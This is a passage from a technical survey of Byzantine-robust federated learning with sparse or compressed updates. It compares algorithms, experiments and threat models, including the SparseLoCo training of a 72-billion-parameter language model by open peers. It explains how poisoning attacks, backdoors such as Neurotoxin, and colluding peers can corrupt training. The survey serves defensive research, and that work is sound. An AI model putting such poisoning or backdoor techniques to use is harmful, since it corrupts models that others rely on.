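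Byz-DASHA-PAGE, also by Rammal and colleagues, eliminates the uncompressed rounds. Each message contains the change in the client's gradient estimate plus a small part of the gap between that estimate and the one the server has stored, so errors shrink continuously. Clients still have to compute a gradient on all their data occasionally.

The proofs for these algorithms require unbiased compression, such as rand-k. Rammal and colleagues therefore designed Byz-EF21 for top-k. Each client sends the largest entries of the difference between its current gradient and its stored estimate. Clients must compute the gradient on all of their data in every round, and the final error is of order (κ + √κ)G² instead of κG². The difference is large when there are few attackers. At κ = 0.01, for example, this is 11 times as large. A variant, Byz-EF21-BC, also compresses the server's messages by broadcasting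 only the largest changes to the model.

*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) made top-k work with small batches. In its algorithm, Byz-EF21-SGDM, clients smooth their gradients with momentum before computing the difference. This also brings the final error back to order κG².

Li and colleagues' Byz-DM21 algorithm smooths the gradient twice. If each new gradient has only a small weight, the second smoothing roughly halves the remaining variance. The same paper presents Byz-VR-DM21, which also computes each batch's gradient at the previous model and uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the momentum, so it needs two gradient computations per round instead of one.

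The next table compares the guarantees for B = 0, leaving out constant factors. The last column shows how many times more rounds an algorithm needs to halve the length of the honest average gradient while that length is well above the final error.

| Algorithm | Compressor | Data used for each gradient | Final squared error | Rounds to halve the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-VR-MARINA | rand-k | batches, sometimes all data | κG²/p | 4 times |
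| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | rand-k | batches, sometimes all data | κG² | 4 times |
| Byz-EF21 | top-k | all data | (κ + √κ)G² | 4 times |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | top-k | batches | κG² | up to 16 times |
| Byz-DM21 | top-k | batches | κG² | up to 16 times |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | top-k | batches, at two models | κG² | up to 8 times |
| RoSDHB | rand-k, shared mask | all data | κG² | 4 times |

An error of order κG² is also the best that robust rules can guarantee with full updates, so clients' separate masks no longer add to the final error at any density. This is the main theoretical argument that a suitable algorithm can remove the weakness caused by sparsification.

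However, the constants in the error bounds differ. The upper bound on the final error is 4κG² for gradient descent with full updates, 18κG² for Byz-EF21-SGDM, 32κG² for Byz-DM21 and at least 216κG² for RoSDHB. With four of twenty clients malicious and the best possible κ of 1/3, they become about 1.3, 6, 11 and at least 72 times G². These are worst-case bounds, so RoSDHB does not necessarily perform worst in practice.

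Density also affects training speed. The proof for Byz-EF21-SGDM limits the learning rate in proportion to k/d, because the stored estimates must keep up with the model. When clients use all their data, the number of rounds can therefore grow in proportion to d/k. When they use small batches and aim for a very small gradient, sampling noise dominates and density no longer matters much. But Li and colleagues' result applies only while the squared gradient length is above 64κG², so training on very uneven data may never reach the stage where noise dominates.

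None of these algorithms reduces G², the disagreement caused by differences in the clients' data. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) reduces it with Com-LAD, which gives every device a copy of the whole training set, divided into parts. In each round, every device averages its gradients over several randomly assigned parts and sends a compressed version. With 20 parts and five per device, the mean squared distance between honest gradients and their average falls to about 16% of its original value, but each device does five times the computation. This suits a data centre but not federated learning, because clients would have to share their data.

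### Tests of the rebuilt vectors

Liu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. They used 5% of the images and divided them equally among twenty clients, nine of them malicious. Clients sent the largest 10% of entries, and the server applied nearest-neighbour mixing before each rule. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Byz-EF21-SGDM.

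| Rule | No attack | Reversed signs | Inner product manipulation | Label flipping | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 80.4 | 77.5 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 70.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.1 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 75.6 | 70.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.3 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 75.5 | 70.3 |

At this density, if the server had filled the gaps with zeros and taken the median of the raw messages, almost no parameter would have changed. Here the median reaches 80% without an attack. Neighbour mixing also fills gaps, so the test does not show how much of the improvement comes from the stored estimates.

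A Little Is Enough still lowers accuracy by about ten points. This fits the theory, because rebuilding the vectors only makes the rules as robust as they are with full updates, where small coordinated shifts already do harm.

Most of the other tests use very small models. Liu and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on a9a, a standard data set with 123 features, and let each client send one value per round, a density of about 0.8%. Byz-EF21-SGDM and Byz-VR-MARINA resisted the attacks better than two simpler methods. Byz-EF21-SGDM converged faster than Byz-VR-MARINA in every case, but it had the advantage of using top-k, while the other methods used rand-k. Even at this density, a client could send every entry of an unchanging gradient within 123 rounds.

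Li and colleagues used the same data set and the same four attacks, with a density of 10%, unevenly distributed data and eight of twenty clients malicious. The server used the geometric median or the coordinate-wise median. Both of their algorithms reached a low training loss quickly and beat Byz-EF21-SGDM, while Byz-VR-MARINA fluctuated strongly under attack.

They also measured the variance of the honest messages, which is closer to the quantity that robust rules depend on. Byz-VR-DM21 kept this variance consistently low, even after training had converged. Byz-DM21 matched Byz-VR-MARINA without ever computing a gradient on all the data.

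Rammal and colleagues tested whether the factor 1/p matters in practice. They trained a logistic regression on phishing-website data with 16 clients, three of them malicious. Byz-DASHA-PAGE and the corrected version of Byz-VR-MARINA converged faster than the original Byz-VR-MARINA. With uneven data, the original also settled further from the solution, as the theory predicts.

In these experiments the attackers reversed their messages, sent manipulated values or trained on false labels. None chose positions to exploit the delay in the stored estimates, for example by targeting entries that honest clients had not refreshed for many rounds. RoSDHB and Byz-DM21 both appeared at AISTATS 2026, and neither paper compares the two.

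### One-bit votes

In signSGD with majority vote, which Bernstein and colleagues proposed in 2018, each client sends only the sign of every gradient entry. For each parameter, the server finds the majority sign and moves the parameter by a fixed amount in the opposite direction. Each client has one vote per parameter, so it cannot gain influence by sending large values.

Attackers can still vote for the wrong sign every time. Suppose each honest client computes the correct sign with probability q. With f attackers among n clients, the correct sign wins on average only if

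(n − f) × q > n/2.

With four attackers among twenty clients, q must exceed 62.5%, and with eight it must exceed 83%. If sampling noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the true gradient entry must be larger than 0.32σ with four attackers and 0.97σ with eight. A parameter with a smaller gradient tends to move the wrong way. More parameters fall below this threshold as the model approaches an optimum. Clients can lower σ by using larger batches.

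Liu and colleagues note that signSGD does not always converge, even without attackers. Suppose a gradient entry is −1 in three batches out of four and +4 in the fourth. Its mean is +0.25, so the parameter should decrease, but the sign is usually negative, so signSGD usually increases it.

Differences between clients can have the same effect. If nine clients have a gradient of −0.1 for some parameter and a tenth has +2, the mean is +0.11, but the vote is nine to one for the negative sign. The convergence guarantee does not cover such cases because it requires the honest gradients to follow identical distributions with a single peak, as Gupta and colleagues point out. Clients in federated learning rarely meet this condition.

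To limit attackers, voting also requires every client to vote on every parameter. If clients voted only on their top 1% of entries, a few colluding clients could again outnumber the honest voters on the parameters the colluders chose.

### Bits, memory and rounds

The table gives the upload and memory requirements for ResNet-20 with 270,000 parameters. The density is 1%, except for majority voting, which covers every parameter. A full vector takes 1.08 MB.

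| Method | Upload per client and round | Vectors each client keeps between rounds | Vectors the server keeps for each client | Full vector before the first round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoSDHB | 10.8 kB | none | 1 | no |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | 17 kB | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | 17 kB | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Byz-DM21 | 17 kB | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Majority vote | 34 kB | none | none | no |

Byz-VR-MARINA would need about 28 kB per round on average if one round in a hundred were uncompressed.

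During a round, clients also need memory for the current model and gradient. Gupta and colleagues count two full vectors per client for RoSDHB and four for Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which take up 2.2 MB and 4.3 MB for this network. For a model with a billion parameters, they would take up 8 GB and 16 GB.

These uploads are between 32 and 100 times smaller than a full vector, but the server still broadcasts the full model every round, except in majority voting. A client in RoSDHB therefore transfers about 1.09 MB per round in uploads and downloads combined, compared with 2.16 MB without compression. If compression more than doubles the number of rounds, total traffic increases. Compression may still be worthwhile where uploads are much slower than downloads.

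Majority voting also shrinks the download, because the server can send back one bit per parameter. A client then transfers about 68 kB per round in total. Byz-EF21-BC achieves a similar reduction by sending compressed changes to the model. With either method, a client that misses a round no longer has the current model and must download either the messages it missed or the full model.

### Clients that take part once

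Stored estimates suit a small group of permanent participants, such as twenty hospitals, but not millions of phones. A phone that takes part once would have to send a full vector, as much data as 63 compressed messages, to create an estimate it would never use again. A phone that returns occasionally has an outdated estimate. In the simulated system of 50,000 clients described earlier, a given client returns about once every hundred rounds. The server would also need 1.08 TB to store one ResNet-20 vector for each of a million phones.

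RoSDHB requires less of the client, which stores nothing between rounds. But its server stores a momentum for each client, and a phone that takes part only once has no earlier updates to average. The server could instead apply the robust rule directly to the values at the shared positions. Attackers would still be unable to choose positions, and every client would still contribute to every parameter in the mask. However, averaging would no longer reduce the random error from the mask, and the convergence proof would no longer apply.

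Majority voting needs no memory on either side, so it is the easiest of the three designs to use with phones. However, its assumptions fit phones worst because users' data differ so much.

Choosing a few clients per round creates another risk. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, at least half of them are malicious in about one round out of 30. No robust rule can protect such a round. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, addresses this with Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, which clips the differences between successive gradients. When the model has moved only a short distance, honest gradients can't have changed much, so the server can clip these differences tightly. This limits the damage that even a malicious majority can do in one round. Malinovskii proves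 that the method is robust when only some clients take part.

The theory for RoSDHB and the Byz- algorithms also doesn't cover clients that take several local training steps. It assumes that clients report gradients, or averages of gradients, at models the server has broadcast, but a FedAvg update combines gradients at models held by only one client. When clients have different data, their models diverge during the local steps, which adds to the spread. Gupta and colleagues leave local steps to future work, and Malinovskii treats local steps and malicious clients in separate chapters.

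The proofs therefore cover different parts of a typical federated system:

- **Top-k:** Byz-EF21, Byz-EF21-SGDM, Byz-DM21 and Byz-VR-DM21 have proofs that allow it. RoSDHB, Byz-VR-MARINA and Byz-DASHA-PAGE require random or otherwise unbiased selection.
- **Only some clients in each round:** Byz-VR-MARINA-PP has a proof, but the algorithm it extends does not support top-k.
- **Several local steps:** none of the algorithms described here has a proof.

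A system in which phones make several local steps, send their top-k entries and rarely return falls outside all of these guarantees.

### Hiding the clients' vectors

RoSDHB and the Byz- algorithms also conflict with secure aggregation, because the server must hold a separate vector for each client. Over many rounds, the server obtains a nearly complete gradient from each client, which may reveal more about the client's data than a single sparse message.

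To take a majority vote, the server needs only the sum of the votes for each parameter, and secure aggregation can provide that sum without revealing any individual vote. But the server then can't check that each hidden vote is +1 or −1. A malicious client could submit −1,000 and decide the result alone, so clients would also have to prove that their votes are valid, which adds computation and communication.

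Clients can instead limit what their messages reveal by adding random noise. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) combines robust aggregation with clipping, noise and two rounds of smoothing like those in Byz-DM21. Its error bound grows with √d and with the strength of the privacy guarantee. The noise makes honest clients' vectors differ more from one another, so malicious vectors are harder to distinguish from them. The experiments cover only small networks on MNIST.

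## Can sparsification itself protect against poisoning?

Some researchers use sparsification to defend against poisoning rather than to save bandwidth. If the server changes only a few parameters in each round, many malicious changes may never reach the model.

### Selecting after averaging

Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, let the server choose the entries once it has combined the updates. Leaving out momentum, each round has four steps:

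1. Each client computes a full update. If the update is longer than a fixed limit, the client shortens it to that limit.
2. The server averages the updates over all clients in the round.
3. It adds the average to a memory vector, which holds everything it has not yet applied.
4. It applies the k largest entries of the memory to the model and resets those entries to zero.

SparseFed uses top-k with error feedback, but with one mask and one memory for the whole system. Suppose two of 100 clients are malicious. The 98 honest clients all propose +0.3 for one parameter and 0 for another, and the two malicious clients propose 0 for the first and −1 for the second. If each client sent only its largest entry and the server averaged each parameter over the clients that sent it, the second parameter would move by the full −1. SparseFed averages over all 100 clients, which gives 0.294 and −0.02, so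 with k = 1 the server applies only the first. For the server to select the second parameter instead in that round, each attacker would have to send about −15 for it, which the length limit is meant to prevent.

However, the −0.02 stays in the memory. If the attackers take part in every round, it grows to −0.30 after 15 rounds and overtakes the honest entry. The server then applies the whole sum, so selection delays the malicious change without reducing its average size.

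A delay can still protect the model if training ends first. Panda and colleagues trained a network with about 6.57 million parameters on CIFAR-10 for 2,400 rounds. With k = 1,000, the server can change at most 2.4 million parameters in that time, so at least 63% keep their initial values.

### The argument for robustness

Panda and colleagues compare the poisoned model with the model that the same training would have produced without attackers. Let D be the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' parameters. The attackers increase D directly in each round, and honest clients increase it indirectly because they compute their gradients on a model the attackers have already shifted.

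To bound the indirect part, they assume that no entry of the honest gradient changes by more than cD when the models differ by D. With full updates, all d entries can change, which adds up to dcD. If the server applies only k entries, the two training runs can differ in at most 2k positions per round. With learning rate η, this gives

new D ≤ (1 + 2kcη) × D + η(ρ + 2γ),

where ρ limits the attackers' direct contribution and γ limits the difference between the average update and the sparse one that the server applies. Without sparsification, d replaces 2k and γ is zero. Sparsification therefore loosens the bound for a single round but slows the growth of the error over many rounds.

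The theoretical gain is large, since 2k is about 66 times smaller than d for 6.57 million parameters and k = 50,000. But the bound is still too loose to guarantee anything. Panda and colleagues show that c = 1/4 is valid for a single-layer network. With this value and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on D grows by a factor of about 2,500 per round, compared with 164,000 for full updates. After three rounds, even the smaller factor gives a limit more than ten billion times the initial difference.

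Another problem is that the proof of the paper's closed formula for the whole of training uses Bernoulli's inequality in a direction that holds only for learning rates of at least 1, whereas the learning rate in the CIFAR experiments peaks at 0.2. The round-by-round inequality above does not depend on that step and gives a reason to expect sparse changes to slow the spread of an error, but the evidence for SparseFed has to come from its experiments.

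### How SparseFed performed

Most of the tests simulated a large population of phones. The CIFAR-10 tests used 10,000 devices, each with five images of a single class, and 100 took part in each round. On average, about two of those 100 were malicious. The malicious devices all sent the same update, trained to make the model misclassify 500 chosen images and scaled to just within the length limit. On FEMNIST, 1,000 of 35,000 devices tried to make the model read every 7 as a 1, and each device took part only once.

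The next table gives the percentage of targeted images that the final model classified the way the attackers wanted. All the defences include the length limit.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 45 | 81 | 100 | did not converge |
| Bulyan | 36 | 82 | 100 | did not converge |
| SparseFed | 5 | 23 | 2 | 3 |

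SparseFed clearly did best, but the exact figures are uncertain. Another table in the same paper, also for CIFAR-10 with 10,000 devices and 200 attackers, gives 26% for SparseFed and 93% for Bulyan.

Protection also lowers accuracy. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model reached 90% with no defence and 88% with the length limit alone. With SparseFed, it reached 87% at k = 50,000, 83% at k = 5,000 and 80% at k = 1,000. Panda and colleagues write that SparseFed lowers test accuracy by no more than one point, which fits the largest k if the baseline is the length limit alone. But for their experiments on this network, the main text gives k as 1,000, and the appendix gives it as 5,000 for most runs.

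The length limit is essential. When Panda and colleagues removed it, the attackers enlarged their updates until malicious entries filled the top k, and the attack succeeded on all the targeted images. Some of SparseFed's advantage over the length limit alone could come from how the server handles momentum, because SparseFed resets the momentum of the entries it has just applied. In a test with the length limit but no momentum or sparsification, the attack succeeded on only about 5% of the targeted images, although the model's accuracy also fell to 53%.

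Panda and colleagues also gave the attackers perfect knowledge of the k entries that the server was about to change. The attackers put all their effort into those entries but gained almost nothing. This attack targets entries that the honest clients chose, whereas the attack in the example above concentrates on a few other entries and lets them build up in the server's memory.

Because the server selects entries after averaging, clients have to upload full updates. A variant uses FetchSGD, in which each client instead sends a sketch, a much smaller table of sums. The server uses the sketches to approximately recover the largest entries of the total update. This variant reduced communication by a factor of ten and still defended against the attack.

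SparseFed also works better with secure aggregation than filters that compare clients, because the server needs only the sum of the updates and a proof that each one has a small enough norm. Panda and colleagues estimate that a recent phone could compute such a proof in under 30 seconds, but they outline the method without implementing it.

### LASA: sparsify first, then filter each layer

In *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, Xu, Zhang and Hu move the selection earlier. In their defence, LASA, clients again send full updates, and the server sets the smallest entries of each update to zero, 30% by default. For each layer of the network, the server then measures the size of each client's update and how strongly one sign predominates among its entries. It discards that layer's updates that are unusual in either respect and averages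 the rest, so a client can contribute to some layers and not to others.

The remaining entries differ from client to client, as they do when clients apply top-k themselves. LASA can tolerate this because it can measure an update's size and balance of signs even when the remaining entries are in different positions.

Xu and colleagues tested LASA against attackers who made up a quarter of the clients and knew every honest update. The next table gives percentage accuracy on FEMNIST, whose data differ naturally between writers. In the ByzMean attack, half of the attackers send a malicious update, here one from A Little Is Enough, and the other half choose their updates so that the average of all updates equals that malicious one.

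| Defence | No attack | Reversed signs | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | ByzMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 84 | 81 | 81 | 59 | 1 |
| Multi-Krum | 83 | 80 | 75 | 26 | 6 |
| Geometric median | 76 | 72 | 23 | 68 | 74 |
| SignGuard | 83 | 79 | 83 | 84 | 84 |
| SparseFed | 84 | 81 | 81 | 60 | 1 |
| LASA | 84 | 82 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

These figures are the best accuracy each run reached, averaged over three runs, so they overstate the performance of a defence that works at first and then collapses. In every column, LASA stayed within about two points of its accuracy without an attack. SignGuard, which does not use sparsification, did almost as well.

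Two further tests indicate that the filter contributes much more than the sparsification. Under Min-Max, accuracy on FEMNIST was 84.2% when the server zeroed 10% of the entries, 84.3% at 30%, 83.8% at 90% and 81.0% at 99%. On a data set of Shakespeare text, accuracy under the same attack was 1.6 points higher at the default of 30% than at 10%, but it was no higher when the attackers added noise. By contrast, when Xu and colleagues doubled the limit on unusual signs from 1.5 to 3, accuracy on FEMNIST under ByzMean fell from 84% to 28%.

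SparseFed did no better than plain averaging here, in sharp contrast to the results of Panda and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the share of attackers, which was 25% here and about 2% in their tests. But SparseFed also reached only 7% accuracy under ByzMean when 5% of the clients were malicious. The settings may also matter, because the limit SparseFed places on the length of updates was probably too loose to have much effect. In another test, the attackers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 0.5 per entry, and SparseFed and plain averaging both reached about 42%. Over 100,000 entries, such a vector has a length of about 158. Panda and colleagues usually set the limit at 5, which would have removed most of the attack.

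Jin and colleagues tested LASA on updates that clients had already sparsified, as one of the baselines for SafeSparse. They plot LASA's accuracy over time but give no numerical values and don't discuss it separately, reporting only that SafeSparse outperformed the other defences in multiple settings. They also used 40% attackers, while Xu and colleagues' tests stopped at 30%. If LASA did worse under these conditions, the cause could be the missing entries or the additional attackers.

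### Sending rankings instead of numbers

Federated ranking, described earlier, limits the information a client can send about each connection in the network. In *FRL*, Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) argue that poisoning succeeds because clients can choose from an enormous range of updates. For a layer with four connections, a client can send 2¹²⁸ different updates if it sends four 32-bit numbers, but only 24 if it ranks the connections.

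A client also cannot send an unusually large ranking. The ranks of four connections, for example, always add up to 10, so moving one connection up means moving another down. With top-k, a client sends fewer numbers but can still give each any value.

Mozaffari and colleagues tested federated ranking on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and unevenly distributed data. Without an attack, its accuracy was 85.3%, almost the same as FedAvg's. Accuracy fell to 79.0% with 10% of the clients malicious and to 69.5% with 20%. With 10% malicious, the trimmed mean reached 56.3% and multi-Krum 58.8%. SignSGD fell from 79.1% without an attack to 39.7% with 10% malicious and 10.0% with 20%. Federated ranking saves less bandwidth than heavy sparsification because every client ranks every connection. It needed 26.2 MB per client, 35% less than FedAvg.

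Gong and colleagues later attacked connections near the cut-off, which did much more damage than reversing the rankings, the attack that Mozaffari and colleagues had treated as the worst case. Gong and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, with evenly distributed data, imply that accuracy falls from 85% to about 30% when 10% of clients are malicious, and to about 24% when 20% are. When the same 20% reversed their rankings instead, accuracy stayed at about 73%. Each client's influence is limited, but the attack in the earlier tests left most of that influence unused.

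Gong and colleagues also compared their full attack with two partial versions. On MNIST, the full attack lowered accuracy by 56% of its original value. Optimising the ranks of all connections lowered it by 24%, and finding the vulnerable connections but only reversing their order lowered it by 25%. Uneven data made the full attack stronger, because when honest clients disagree about more connections, more of the totals lie close to the cut-off.

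They then tried a defence that resembles the mask check in SafeSparse. The server counts how many of a client's top-ranked connections also appear in other clients' selections, splits the clients into two groups by their average overlap, and removes the group with less overlap. On CIFAR-10, the attack still lowered accuracy by 65% of its original value, compared with 72% without the defence. Honest clients already disagree about the connections near the cut-off, so attackers who manipulate only those connections do not stand out. The check also removed honest clients, and when there was no attack it reduced accuracy from 85% to 76%. This is direct evidence that a mask check can fail against attackers who choose positions carefully, although rankings differ from top-k masks.

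### Who chooses the positions, and when

The designs differ in who decides which parameters may change and at what point in the round.

| Method | Who chooses the positions | When | Smaller uploads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client top-k | each client | before sending | yes |
| Shared random mask | server | before clients send | yes |
| LASA | server, for each update | after receiving, before averaging | no |
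| SparseFed | server | after averaging | only with sketches |
| Federated ranking | clients, by adding up ranks | after receiving all rankings | about a third smaller |

With client top-k, attackers can make up a larger share of a parameter's contributors by sending parameters that few honest clients send. The other designs prevent this because every client supplies a value or a rank for each position under consideration. In LASA, this holds as long as the server's average includes the entries it has zeroed.

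Adding server-side selection to client top-k could make poisoning more effective. In the earlier example with 100 clients, suppose each client sends only its largest entry and the server then applies only the averaged entry that is largest in magnitude. If the server divides each sum by all 100 clients, the malicious entry is −0.02 and the honest one is 0.294, so it applies the honest one. If it instead divides by the number of clients that sent that entry, the malicious entry is −1 and the honest one is 0.3, so it applies the malicious change and holds back the honest one.

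### Backdoors and general damage

Selection after averaging does little against attackers who want to lower accuracy in general, because they can push the parameters that honest clients are changing in the opposite direction. If 75 of 100 clients send the same update and 25 send its reverse, the average is half the honest update. Its k largest entries are in the same positions as they would be without the attack, so selecting them removes none of the damage.

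Panda and colleagues tested an untargeted attack on Fashion-MNIST. The error was 20% under SparseFed and 90% under both the trimmed mean and Bulyan. They do not report the error for the length limit alone, so the test does not separate the limit's effect from that of selection.

Backdoors are different because they often depend on parameter changes that training on honest data would not produce. Those parameters are the most likely to fall outside honest clients' top k. Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack from 2022, deliberately writes the backdoor into parameters that honest clients rarely change, so that later honest updates are less likely to overwrite it. Client top-k would suit such an attack well, because those parameters also receive the fewest honest updates.

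Panda and colleagues' experiments do not include Neurotoxin, and its likely effect on SparseFed is mixed. In the two-parameter example, honest clients leave the second parameter alone, and a malicious change to it needs 15 rounds to enter the top k. Honest clients' repairs are delayed in the same way. If their average correction is 0.002 per round, the accumulated correction takes 147 rounds to reach the 0.294 needed to enter the top k. With plain averaging, the repair would start immediately.

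The closest evidence comes from a language model trained on Reddit posts, where attackers took part in a single round near the end of training and inserted a backdoor sentence. The model learned the backdoor slightly faster under SparseFed than under the length limit alone, but it also lost it much faster. The attackers did not try to place the backdoor in parameters that honest updates barely change, as Neurotoxin does, so the test does not show how long such a backdoor would last.

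## Where do untrusted participants send sparse updates today, and how serious is the threat there?

Jin and colleagues made eight of twenty clients malicious, and Liu and colleagues made nine of twenty malicious. An attacker would struggle to control that large a share of clients in a system that runs on phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) consider at most 0.1% of clients practical for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, compared with the 20% to 50% assumed in earlier work. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples on a device, and the app then trains on them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the device and writes the update directly. Choosing a mask freely and reversing signs after training both require model poisoning, so the 0.01% limit applies to both attacks.

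### How many clients an attacker can control

The Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a device costs about $25, so the hardware alone would cost about $6.25 billion. Even 0.01% of clients would be 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to evade anti-malware services and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone inside the company could reach a larger share of clients through the app itself, but would probably control the server too.

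These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones. They also suit large populations best. For an app with 10,000 users, 20% is 2,000 phones, which would cost $50,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator already prevents Sybil attacks, in which one attacker registers many clients. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still lists Sybil attacks as a prominent form of collusion.

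The next table gives the percentage accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured under plain averaging. Purchase is a data set of customer purchases.

| Data set | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust at practical shares of malicious clients. Their results for data poisoning support this, but their results for model poisoning are less reassuring. One attacker per 10,000 clients lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by ten points, and they call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a production system. Simple defences did much better than plain averaging. With 1% of clients malicious, the robust rules lost less than one point in most settings,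 and limiting the length of updates protected as well as more elaborate rules.

Federated systems run among hospitals or banks have at most about a hundred clients, and all of them take part in every round, so one compromised hospital among twenty makes up 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in these systems because contracts bind the clients and professionals maintain their software. They found data poisoning completely ineffective there, even against plain averaging.

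Later reviews raise other problems with the experiments. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2025 benchmark covers 15 attacks and 17 defences, object that researchers usually test a defence in isolation against a few attacks. Raj and colleagues add that papers differ so much in data sets, attack settings and metrics that it is hard to judge which methods would work in real deployments. Neither criticism establishes what share of attackers is realistic. A test with 40% attackers can show where a defence fails, but it gives little idea of how often that would happen on phones.

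### What client sampling changes

A server with millions of clients picks only a few of them per round, so the number of attackers varies from round to round. If a share p of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, the chance of at least one attacker is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

The table gives the chance that attackers form a majority, meaning at least six of the ten clients. It also gives this chance for 50 clients, where a majority means at least 26.

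| Malicious share | At least one of 10 | Majority of 10 | At least one of 50 | Majority of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.5% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.9% | practically zero |
| 20% | 89% | 0.64% | over 99.99% | 0.00005% |

If attackers control 20% of clients and each round samples ten, then over 1,000 rounds about 890 will include an attacker and about six will have an attacker majority. If they control 0.1%, about ten rounds will include an attacker, and a majority will never occur in practice.

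With full updates, a robust rule therefore almost always has an honest majority. With sparse updates, a lone attacker can still decide many parameters if the server averages each parameter over only the clients that sent it. When ten clients use random masks at a density of 1%, the chance that none of the nine honest clients sends a particular parameter is 0.99⁹, or 91%. In ResNet-20, the attacker would be the only contributor for about 2,470 of the 2,700 entries it sends.

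Sampling still limits the total damage. In a round that includes a malicious client, the attacker controls about a tenth of the parameters that change, but if 0.1% of clients are malicious, such a round comes only once in a hundred. Averaged over training, about one change in a thousand is malicious, as with full updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise report that the number of clients per round made no difference to robustness. This makes untargeted attacks on phones less worrying, but it is less reassuring about backdoors, which may need only a few large changes late in training.

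### Strangers training language models

The clearest public example of strangers sending sparse updates is the training of language models over the internet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters and let anyone join without approval. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly open run that trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Both runs used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. Two other large runs, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, admitted only approved participants.

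The 72-billion-parameter run used SparseLoCo, an algorithm that Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. In each round, every participant, or peer, takes these steps:

1. It trains its copy of the model for 30 steps and subtracts the result from the shared model. The difference is called a pseudo-gradient and is an update with its sign reversed.
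2. It adds 0.95 times the entries it held back earlier.
3. It divides the vector into blocks of 4,096 entries and keeps the 64 largest in each block.
4. It rounds each of these values to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits, and adds a 12-bit index.

The density is 64/4,096, or about 1.6%. A message contains 14 bits for every 64 parameters, 146 times fewer than it would at 32 bits per parameter. Jin and colleagues tested their defence at densities of 40% and above, so the density in the largest open run was far below the range they tested.

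Sparsification also improved the model. In tests on a model with 512 million parameters, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70 at a density of 3.1%, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo, a similar method that sends every entry, and 2.69 for ordinary training with synchronisation at every step. When Sarfi and colleagues replaced top-k with random positions at the same density, the loss rose to 2.98. A shared random mask like the one in RoSDHB might therefore raise the loss considerably here, although they did not report testing that design.

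The argument that attackers can control only a tiny share of clients does not apply to these runs. An average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round of the 72-billion-parameter run, with a maximum of 20. At that average, one peer had about 6% of the weight, and four would have had 24%. Each peer was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so four peers would need 32. That is expensive, but a well-funded attacker would not need a botnet. Participants run their own software, so an attacker can send false updates without breaking into anyone's device. Random sampling does not limit attackers' participation either, because the system gives priority to peers with high scores, and an attacker with a good score can take part in every round.

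The system scales each message relative to the median length, so a peer cannot dominate by sending huge values. It then sums each entry and divides by the number of contributing peers, including those that did not send that entry. Colluding peers can still outweigh the honest ones. Suppose there are 17 messages, each of length 1 after scaling. Thirteen are honest and have disjoint masks, and the other four are identical messages from attackers. The honest part of the average has length √13/17, or 0.21, and the malicious part has length 4/17, or 0.24. If the honest messages overlap and each pair has an inner product of 0.16, the honest part grows to 0.36. None of the three papers measures this overlap.

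The limit on a message's Euclidean length also lets an attacker concentrate its changes in fewer entries. A message that changes only a hundredth of the usual number of entries can make each change ten times as large without exceeding the limit.

In the smaller run, the server scaled every message to length 1, combined the messages, and kept only the sign of each parameter's change. This makes every change the same size, which removes the benefit of averaging. A sum of 0.001 moves a parameter as far as a sum of 10, so a small malicious contribution can decide the direction wherever the honest contributions nearly cancel.

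### Checking an update by its effect on the loss

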